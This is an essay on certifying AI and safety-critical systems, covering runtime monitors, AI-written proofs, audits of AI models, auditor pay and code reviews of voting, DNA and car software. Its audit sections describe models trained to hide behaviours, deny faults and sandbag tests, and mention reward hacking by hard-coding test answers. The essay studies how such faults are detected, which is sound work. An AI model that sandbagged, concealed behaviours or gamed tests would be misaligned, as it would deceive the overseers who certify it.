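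The monitor might follow a simple rule that lets the car continue only if the clear distance is at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. An engineer can prove that a car obeying this rule stops before any stationary obstacle, whatever the network proposes. On ice, however, the deceleration might be only 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 210 metres. The proof, though still correct, would not apply there because it assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

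This design appeals to certifiers because the network can change without invalidating the proof about the monitor. The certifier would have to verify the monitor, confirm that the controller can't bypass it or feed it invented measurements, and test the sensors and brakes. The approach works best where a safe fallback exists. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A monitor that rejects too many actions also makes the product useless.

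### Proofs written by AI

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example, completed in 2009, is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI is now reducing that work, because a language model can write a proof that a conventional program then checks.

Loops cause much of the difficulty. Suppose a pump program repeatedly adds 1 millilitre to a patient's total dose for as long as the total is no more than 9. To prove that the total never exceeds 10, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every repetition. "The total is at most 10" works here because the total starts at 0 and the program adds 1 only when the total is 9 or less. In longer programs, finding the invariant takes insight.

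*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) explains that language models can often suggest plausible invariants from the program text alone because they were trained on many similar examples. According to the paper, they are unsuitable as verifiers on their own, so a separate tool must check each suggestion. A wrong guess then wastes computing time but does not invalidate the proof.

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well AI models could write programs and prove them correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with largely automatic proof checking, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. *Verina*, by Zhe Ye and colleagues, also asked models to write the specifications.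 The best model at the time produced correct code for 61% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51%, and a successful proof in a single attempt for under 4%. Models have since become much better at proofs, so these figures are out of date.

AI can also help build verification tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 neural network contest, settled 3,108 problems on the main track and incurred no penalties for wrong answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A certifier would still want checkable proofs from it, as from any other verifier.

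Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to state the right property to prove. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI system rewarded for finished proofs might well submit such a program. A careful reader can catch this omission but would find it much harder to notice what is missing from fifty pages of formal requirements for a care robot, especially if the same AI system wrote the requirements and the program.

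The proof also needs a model of everything outside the program. For the pump, the model has to cover whether the motor delivers the amount the software specifies and whether a kink in the tube blocks the flow. Engineers have to learn these things by measuring real pumps.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to become the main form of assurance for the most capable AI systems. *Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) argues that such proofs are the only path to controllable AI at or beyond the human level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework. It requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification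 according to the world model. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

One argument for this programme is that tests are weak evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. A proof about every permitted action doesn't have that weakness. A proof checker can also remain simple even if the AI that wrote the proof is far more capable than any human reviewer. And if AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, their past difficulty is a poor reason to dismiss them.

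Critics mostly attack the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that their link to the physical world always rests on measurement and approximation. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biology can supply, and accurate data about the people exposed to the molecule. Dickson also doubts that AI will close this gap soon enough to help, since better reasoning can't replace missing measurements. Specifications are another problem. "Do not harm anyone" has no accepted formal definition, and a general assistant affects people in too many ways to list.

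Supporters can reply that engineers have never needed a perfect model. Bridge designers estimate loads cautiously and add a margin, and a world model can likewise include every outcome that scientists consider plausible. This reply is convincing for a machine with a narrow job and well-understood physics. But for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for advice, a cautious world model would include so many possible harms that the verifier would have to reject almost every useful answer.

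The two sides disagree less about narrow safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include DNA synthesisers, machines that make genetic material to order. Dickson's objection would apply to a proof that a synthesiser never makes anything harmful, but proving that its software refuses every order without a valid approval from a designated authority is ordinary software verification. The certifier would also need evidence that nobody can tamper with the hardware, and biologists would still have to decide which sequences to approve.

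## Experiments on auditors' access and pay

Nobody can yet supply useful proofs about most large AI models, so certifying them depends on how good examiners are at finding faults. Researchers can measure this by giving examiners something whose true condition is already known. Experiments with AI models that researchers had deliberately altered tested how much an examiner's access matters. An experiment with Indian factories, whose pollution researchers measured separately, tested how much it matters who pays the examiner.

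### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models had mostly been able only to query them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying is not enough. Auditors cannot test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter.

They add that a black-box auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If it was the filter, somebody who steals the model without it might get the answer. A maker who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match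 how it reached the answer.

White-box access makes some searches far more efficient. Suppose an auditor is looking for a slight change to a photograph that makes a network misread a road sign. A small photograph, 224 pixels square with three colours, consists of about 150,000 numbers. With the weights, the auditor can calculate in a single pass how the output would respond to a change in each number, and then adjust all the numbers together. Without the weights, the auditor could estimate these responses by changing one number at a time, but that would take about 150,000 queries for each adjustment. Other methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as inefficient imitations of the white-box method.

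An auditor with the weights can also train the model further to check for dangerous abilities that the maker's safety training only suppressed. Or the auditor can examine the activations, for example to test whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence of even-handedness than a large set of sample conversations. A successful classifier wouldn't prove bias, since the activations might encode a user's politics without affecting the answers.

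Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. The maker's own test results show which tests are missing, and a description of the people who rated the model's answers during training may suggest a bias. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access together are "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply written within weeks, the algorithm auditor mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the reasons to the engineers. An auditor who also had to fix faults, mathbabe argues, would be tempted to report only fixable ones. To see how a system treated real people, mathbabe prefers to use all the available historical data rather than guess which inputs matter.

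This is a good answer for a program that has already ranked thousands of hospital patients. But a certifier often examines a product before anyone has used it, when no such records exist. Even once it is in use, the records provide little evidence about a rare failure that hasn't happened yet.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. It also says the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing.

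### An AI investigator and 56 altered models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on models with known faults. They trained 56 altered versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions always flatter the user, while others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

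The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the altered model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each altered model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations, far more than human auditors could have carried out.

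| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

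The best tool, at 58.0%, had the altered model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. This counts as black-box access because it involves only inputs and outputs, but many commercial chat services don't offer it, so a certifier might have to ask the maker for it.

The effect of the five white-box tools varied with how the models had been trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the same weaker training. With models that had received the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on average. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by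 more than 2.1 points.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to turn into a correct answer. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into features that people can label. Some of the altered models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. In these models, the tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

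The autoencoder worked much better on another behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

The investigator often didn't use a tool it was offered. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a second model to write the prompts, the investigator never used it. Other tools distracted the investigator. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did otherwise.

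A human certifier could make the same mistakes, so access to the weights is of little use without people who have the skill and time to use it. But the ranking of the tools may not last. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when Anthropic released it in 2025, and today's best models are far more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may make better use of the evidence they have. A stronger investigator might well gain more from white-box tools in particular, since their output is harder to interpret. On the other hand, behaviours trained in on purpose may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

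White-box tools have also improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. AI investigators with this tool outperformed those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the tool's own developers and a single altered model.

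### A blind test with human examiners

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a smaller experiment with people. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its real ability during a test. A model that hid its ability to help with cyberattacks might be released with too few safeguards.

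One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were benign. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find out which were which. They could read transcripts, write their own prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. They therefore had white-box access from the start, but they couldn't yet train the models.

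The team classified one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, although the rules of the game encouraged extreme figures. The only model they declared fit for release was in fact sandbagging. The probes had flagged that model, but the team didn't trust them, partly because harmless habits of speech in other models also triggered the probes.

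The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained models on a single correct answer and checked whether their test scores jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the benign models. But they became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had identified correctly, so they finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 right on average.

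Later analysis showed that this training would have restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the team hadn't had time to try it on the relevant test for the second one. The training also raised the scores of some benign models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A certifier who wants to find out how dangerous a model could be may not need to know why its score rose, and can train the model first and judge it by the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do something similar.

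The experiment had only one team and five models, too few to give a reliable detection rate. In an easier practice round with five other models, the same kind of examination found one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The main test also resembled fraud more than accident, because people had built the models to defeat the examiners.

### What the examiners did not get

These results count against part of what Casper and colleagues argue. The best black-box tools in AuditBench beat every white-box tool, and in the British test a team with access to the models' activations did worse than chance. Having the weights did not by itself improve verdicts. This partly supports the European rule that a notified body must exhaust other means before it can examine a model, provided the body tests as thoroughly as the best black-box tools allow.

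Other parts of Casper and colleagues' argument still hold. Ordinary chat, the least demanding form of access, failed to reveal the planted behaviour in almost two thirds of the AuditBench runs. The training that exposed a sandbagging model in the British test requires white-box access under their definition. Neither experiment involved their strongest technical example, using a system's weights to search for inputs that make it fail.

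Neither experiment tested the use of source code, training records or interviews with staff. The British rules forbade the examiners to work out which public model each of the five came from, because they could then have compared its scores with the original's. A certifier would ask the developer which model it was. One of the benign models was a copy of a small public model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The examiners had the original as a trusted reference, but still put the chance that the copy was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An honest record of how the copy was made would have resolved the confusion in minutes.

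Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest at Anthropic in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Those three teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Four teams are too few to prove much, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. But it suggests that experiments that withhold the training data may understate what a well-informed certifier could find.

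### Whether anyone can read the weights

White-box access would be much more useful if a certifier could read a network's weights as an engineer reads code. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to start interpreting a network, because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this view is mostly mistaken. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in the open model Qwen3-32B, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many of the odd combinations of things that a neuron responds to are related. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument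 a working hypothesis and says the 90% estimate depends on how strictly one defines a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by studying what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

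Understanding a model's neurons is still far from enough to predict its behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a different Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but a certifier concerned about rare failures also needs to know about the 5% of cases the model got wrong.

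There are also a great many neurons to review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a reviewer would have to work out how they combine to produce a single word, and then do it again for the next.

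Reading the weights can already help with narrower questions. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comparing a model's neurons before and after its final training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. To do this, a certifier would need the earlier version of the model as well as the finished one. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A certifier with the weights may therefore be able to refute a maker's claim to have removed something from a model.

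### Who pays the auditor

Good access helps little if the auditor would prefer not to find problems. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

The safeguards are strict on paper. Auditors need relevant degrees and must renew their certification every two years. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the pollution readings and having a laboratory analyse them. Some auditors were therefore evidently not taking all the readings.

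Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. At half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
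- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced re-check by independent engineers.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the re-checks showed the readings to be.

Under the old arrangements, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more honest people.

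The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits might have much less effect in a place where penalties are rare.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

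The old system in Gujarat resembles the European one for AI, in which the maker chooses and pays a notified body. Europe's accreditation and designation procedures are probably stricter than Gujarat's certification of auditors, but similar safeguards in Gujarat did not prevent dishonest reports. An authority could collect the fees and assign the certifiers without changing the examination itself. Random assignment would be harder where perhaps only two or three bodies understand a given kind of system.

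Re-checks would work for only some of what an AI certifier does. A second team can measure again how often a face-recognition system makes false matches and compare the figures. But two honest certifiers may disagree about whether the training data are representative enough. If their pay depended on agreeing, each certifier would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that whoever hires an inspector secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this for pollution, because pollution levels vary enough on their own. For AI, it might be the most practical re-check. With a maker's cooperation, a regulator could submit a model with a planted fault, like those in AuditBench, as if it were an ordinary application. An honest certifier might still miss the fault, as the British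 examiners did, so the regulator would have to give the same model to several certifiers before concluding that one had not properly examined it.

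## What independent experts found in the code of systems in use

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were faulty because they had planted the faults themselves. Nobody starts with that knowledge of a commercial product, but outside experts occasionally get to read the source code of a system that is already in use and that somebody has declared fit for use. The best-documented cases involve voting machines in California, a DNA program in New York and the throttle software in Toyota cars. People wrote all of this code by hand, which made it easier to review than a neural network's weights.

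### California's voting machines

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia voting systems that the state had already certified. According to the California Secretary of State, separate teams read each vendor's source code, attacked its machines and studied its documents, and another team assessed access for voters with disabilities.

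Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, led the team that read Sequoia's code. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, reports that 42 researchers took part in the whole project and had less than two months. Sequoia's code ran to over 800,000 lines, or about 100,000 for each of the team's eight members, and it took a week to arrive. To protect the vendor's secrets, the team worked in a small windowless room at Berkeley with its own lock, a monitored alarm, a safe for the disk drives and a network with no outside connection. The voting machines were in another secure room in Sacramento, so Blaze's team worked closely with the people attacking Sequoia's machines there.

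All three code teams found serious weaknesses, and many of the mistakes were elementary. Wagner, who led the code reviews, gives examples in his slides, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*. Sequoia had invented its own way of encrypting passwords, which turned "sekret" into the same word with three more letters on the end. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Diebold's program also set aside memory for a single character and then wrote an entire file name there, overwriting the memory that followed. Its touchscreens stored votes in the order people cast them, each with a time stamp, so an official who had noted the order of voters could work out how each of them had voted.

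Some design flaws were worse than these mistakes. After an election, staff connected each Hart voting machine to a computer at county headquarters. That computer could install new software on the machine, which accepted the software without checking its source. Errors in the computer's own program also let a connected machine take control of it. Someone who tampered with one voting machine could therefore infect the county's computer, which would then infect every machine connected to it later.

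In *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007) stress that Hart deliberately built the unprotected network connections into the system. A test against Hart's specification would probably have passed them. The reviewers tested parts of the attack on the county's computer but ran out of time to test it from start to finish.

Critics of electronic voting had worried that a dishonest vendor might hide a back door in its code. Blaze thought a well-disguised back door would be almost impossible to find, but that an attacker would hardly need one because the code had so many ordinary mistakes to exploit.

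### What the testing laboratories had checked

Independent laboratories had tested these systems before California certified them, and Blaze was "at a loss to explain" how any of them had passed. Part of the reason is probably that the laboratories tested against federal standards from 2002, which emphasized accurate counting and the equipment's ability to withstand heat, damp and rough handling. The standards did require a laboratory to read the source code, but largely to check its style and structure, such as whether programmers had named things consistently, written comments and kept each module short. A laboratory could do all of this without considering what a hostile voter might do with an exposed network socket.

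The vendors also chose and paid the laboratories, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. In early 2007 the public learned that federal officials had temporarily barred one laboratory, Ciber, from approving new systems. Ciber had tested the software of many American voting systems, but it could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests.

The vendors objected that the attackers in the University of California's review had worked in a laboratory, with plenty of time and inside knowledge, and without the seals, locked storage, poll workers and audits of a real election. Blaze thought it unfair to call the attacks unrealistic, since they had succeeded because the voting machines' own security mechanisms didn't work.

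A password that fails in a laboratory will also fail in a polling station, but a county might still catch the tampering another way. Inguva and colleagues say a manual check of the paper records would defend against some of their attacks. They did not judge whether California should use Hart's system, because that also depends on procedures outside the code.

On 3 August 2007, the legal deadline, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. The strictest conditions applied to touchscreens from Diebold and Sequoia. Each polling place could generally use only one, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count all of its paper records by hand. Counties could use Hart's machines more widely, under tighter security. Bowen also withdrew approval from a system made by a fourth vendor, ES&S, and reapproved it with conditions in January 2008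 after a separate code review. Blaze was not optimistic that better procedures would be enough, because the systems needed a new design.

### A DNA program that discarded evidence

When several people have handled a gun, a crime laboratory may find a mixture of their DNA on it. New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to calculate how strongly such a mixture implicates a suspect. The news organisation ProPublica reports that the office's laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years and received samples from about 50 jurisdictions, some as far away as Montana and Texas.

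FST compares two hypotheses, one in which the suspect contributed to the mixture and one in which the suspect did not. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if the suspect did not)

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favour. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 locations in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the 15 ratios together. The laboratory described a result between 10 and 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, between 100 and 1,000 as "strong", and above 1,000 as "very strong".

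For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the program, even under a court order to keep it confidential, saying it was proprietary. Almost all judges admitted FST's results anyway. In 2016 the federal judge Valerie Caproni became the first to order the laboratory to hand over the source code, in a case about illegal possession of two guns. FST had given a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. The defence's experts could read the code but not discuss it publicly.

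In the code of FST, a DNA analysis program, independent experts found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the function adds up the population frequencies of the genetic variants detected at each locus. If the total reaches 97% in any of four reference populations, FST discards the locus, whether the evidence there would have helped the prosecution or the defense.

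Suppose that 14 loci together give a ratio of 300, and the fifteenth gives 0.2, which favours the suspect. With all 15 loci, the ratio is 60, or "moderate" support. If FST discards the fifteenth, the ratio is 300, or "strong" support, and the defence cannot tell from the laboratory's report that any data are missing.

The function was not in the version of FST that New York State's forensic science commission had approved. The commission had relied on a validation study in which the laboratory tested FST on DNA mixtures from known contributors. Soon after casework began in April 2011, staff found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew its results. They took FST offline, rewrote parts of it and started using it again that summer. They did not repeat the full study or tell the commission, so the verification record described a program that the laboratory no longer used.

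The laboratory checked the new version on only 12 samples, two of which lost data at one locus each, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019).

In October 2017 Caproni unsealed the code at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published it, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to run FST on all 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, once with the function on and once with it off. The function discarded data from 104 of the mixtures, nearly a quarter.

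They first compared the mixtures with the people who had contributed to them. The function changed the verbal category in 36 of 1,245 comparisons, or 2.9%. Three results changed from correctly supporting a person's contribution to being evidence against it, and one changed in the opposite direction. At that rate, a check of 12 comparisons would have about a 70% chance of showing no change of category, so the laboratory's small check could easily have missed the effect.

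They then took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed. The category changed in 115 of these 28,000 comparisons, or 0.4%. Five results newly implicated an innocent person, including one that had been inconclusive, and five others stopped doing so. FST wrongly implicated someone in 23 comparisons with the function and 23 without it. In this test, therefore, the function wasn't biased against innocent people overall, and Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had intended it to be. But it did change which innocent people FST implicated, so a defendant could still be wrongly implicated because of it.

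Most of the changes affected weak evidence. Among the non-contributors' results that lay between 0.001 and 1,000 in at least one version, 39% changed category.

The laboratory defended FST. Eugene Lien, one of its technical leaders, said in a 2017 affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need to go to the commission. The laboratory's lawyer wrote that published criticisms reflected a misunderstanding of the code. The laboratory could also point out that it reported only the lowest of four ratios, one for each reference population, which favours the defendant. It may be right that most results would have been much the same without the function. But discarding data from a quarter of the test mixtures seems to have changed the method.

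The critics had interests too. Nathaniel Adams had reviewed the code for the defence in the federal case before he helped measure the function's effect, and two of Matthews's co-authors worked for the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants. These interests matter less because the code is public, and anyone who doubts the critics' figures can run it again.

### NASA's review of Toyota's throttle

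In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the linkage in the 2002 Camry with sensors, a motor and a computer. In the following years, many drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles because pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. In 2010 Congress asked the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to find out whether the electronics were also a cause, and NHTSA brought in NASA.

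No outside certifier had read the throttle software before the cars went on sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and those standards did not cover how carmakers should develop or check software.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) covers hardware, software and drivers' complaints. The software team spent four months on more than 280,000 lines of code, mainly from the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. To keep the code confidential, the team worked in rooms Toyota controlled and on computers Toyota supplied. It met Toyota's engineers every day and sent them over 100 requests, according to the report's software appendix. Toyota flew in specialists to answer questions in person. The team used three static analysers, because such tools tend to find different problems, and applied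 model checking to the parts of the program it most suspected. It also built working models of the software and compared them with real cars.

NASA found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself, and no evidence that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings drivers described. But it found that two specific faults in the pedal's sensors could together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the pedal. In one customer's car, a hair-thin growth of tin had caused one of the two faults.

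The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (press release, U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). NASA had been more careful, writing in its report that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove such complex electronics and software free of errors, and that a lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it. Michael Kirsch, who led the study, said that it "can't say it's impossible" (Los Angeles Times, *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*).

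NASA also limited its conclusion to what its tools could detect. It did not assess how Toyota managed hazards during development. It could not observe the inside of the engine computer while it was running, or recover evidence from customers' cars, because the cars kept no record of what the software was doing before an incident. NASA recommended that NHTSA consider the kinds of controls that the rail, aerospace, military and medical sectors apply to safety-critical functions.

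Test driving could not have settled the question either. Drivers reported about one unintended acceleration for every 1.4 billion miles. Toyota told NASA that it had driven 35 million miles to test the whole system. Even if electronics had caused every reported incident, the chance of one occurring in that many miles would have been only about one in 40.

### The plaintiffs' review

People suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how he led seven engineers who began reading Toyota's code in a secure room in January 2012. They built on NASA's work and had much more time than NASA did.

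| | Review for the regulator | Review for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | Four months in 2010 | About 18 months from January 2012 |
| Place | Rooms in California that Toyota controlled | A secure room in Maryland |
| Cars covered | Mainly the four-cylinder 2005 Camry | Several models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Code of the chip that monitors the main processor | Not supplied | Read in full for some models |
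| Tests with the main software | Models, test benches and cars | Processor simulator and cars |
| Finding | No software defect that alone causes unintended acceleration | Defects that can cause it |

Barr presented the findings to a jury in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. The engine computer runs 24 small programs, called tasks, and a table in its memory has one bit for each task. If a task's bit flips, the task stops. One task, which Barr called Task X, calculates how far to open the throttle. If Task X stops, another task keeps the throttle at the last calculated position, and the accelerator pedal has no effect.

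Toyota had built in several layers of protection, but Barr found gaps in all of them. The software kept a second copy of many important values to detect damage, but it did not do this for the task table or the throttle command. All five fail-safe modes NASA had described were inside Task X, so they would stop if it did. The watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer if the software stalls, could not detect that most of the tasks had stopped.

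In a test on a real Camry, engineers stopped Task X while cruise control was returning the car to 68 miles an hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds. The test did not measure how often the task stops in ordinary driving.

A bit might flip because of an electrical disturbance or because another part of the program writes to the wrong place in memory. Barr argued that NASA had been too reassured about both causes. By Barr's account, Toyota told NASA that the main processor's memory had hardware to correct flipped bits, when it had none. Toyota also said the program used at most 41% of its stack, a region of memory for temporary data. Barr's team calculated that the maximum was 94%, before counting functions that call themselves, which can use more. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite adjacent data, which in this case included the operating system's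 data.

NASA's report lists memory correction among the system's protections, so if Barr is right, part of the report's reassurance depended on a wrong answer from Toyota, the company under review. Toyota could not have checked everything itself, either. One of its witnesses said the company never received the monitor chip's source code and did not review the chip's software.

Barr's explanation of the crash is less certain than the findings about the code. Barr admitted that nobody could identify with certainty which defect was responsible, because restarting the car erases the evidence. The monitor chip also cuts the engine's power if the driver presses or releases the brake after Task X has stopped. For Barr's theory to work, the driver would probably have had to be braking already when the task stopped, but the software should normally have closed the throttle by then. Barr replied that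 the chip's check was not completely reliable, and that drivers who pump the brakes often don't release them fully. In slides on the case, Phil Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, took 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open during braking (Koopman, 2014).

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury concluded that defects in the software had caused the 2007 crash, which injured the driver and killed her passenger. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before it could add punitive damages. In 2015, however, NHTSA dismissed Barr's theories as unproven and about a different vehicle, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, which is highly critical of the agency. In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), NHTSA refused another request to make Toyota correct its throttle software.

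The two reviews contradict each other less than the headlines did. NASA looked for a defect of this kind, didn't find one and said that one might exist. Barr's team had a paying client who wanted it to find one, but it also had four times as long and access to code that NASA never saw. If a single flipped bit can disable both the throttle control and most of its fail-safes, a certifier has good reason to send the design back without settling what caused the crash or whether such a failure has ever happened on a road.

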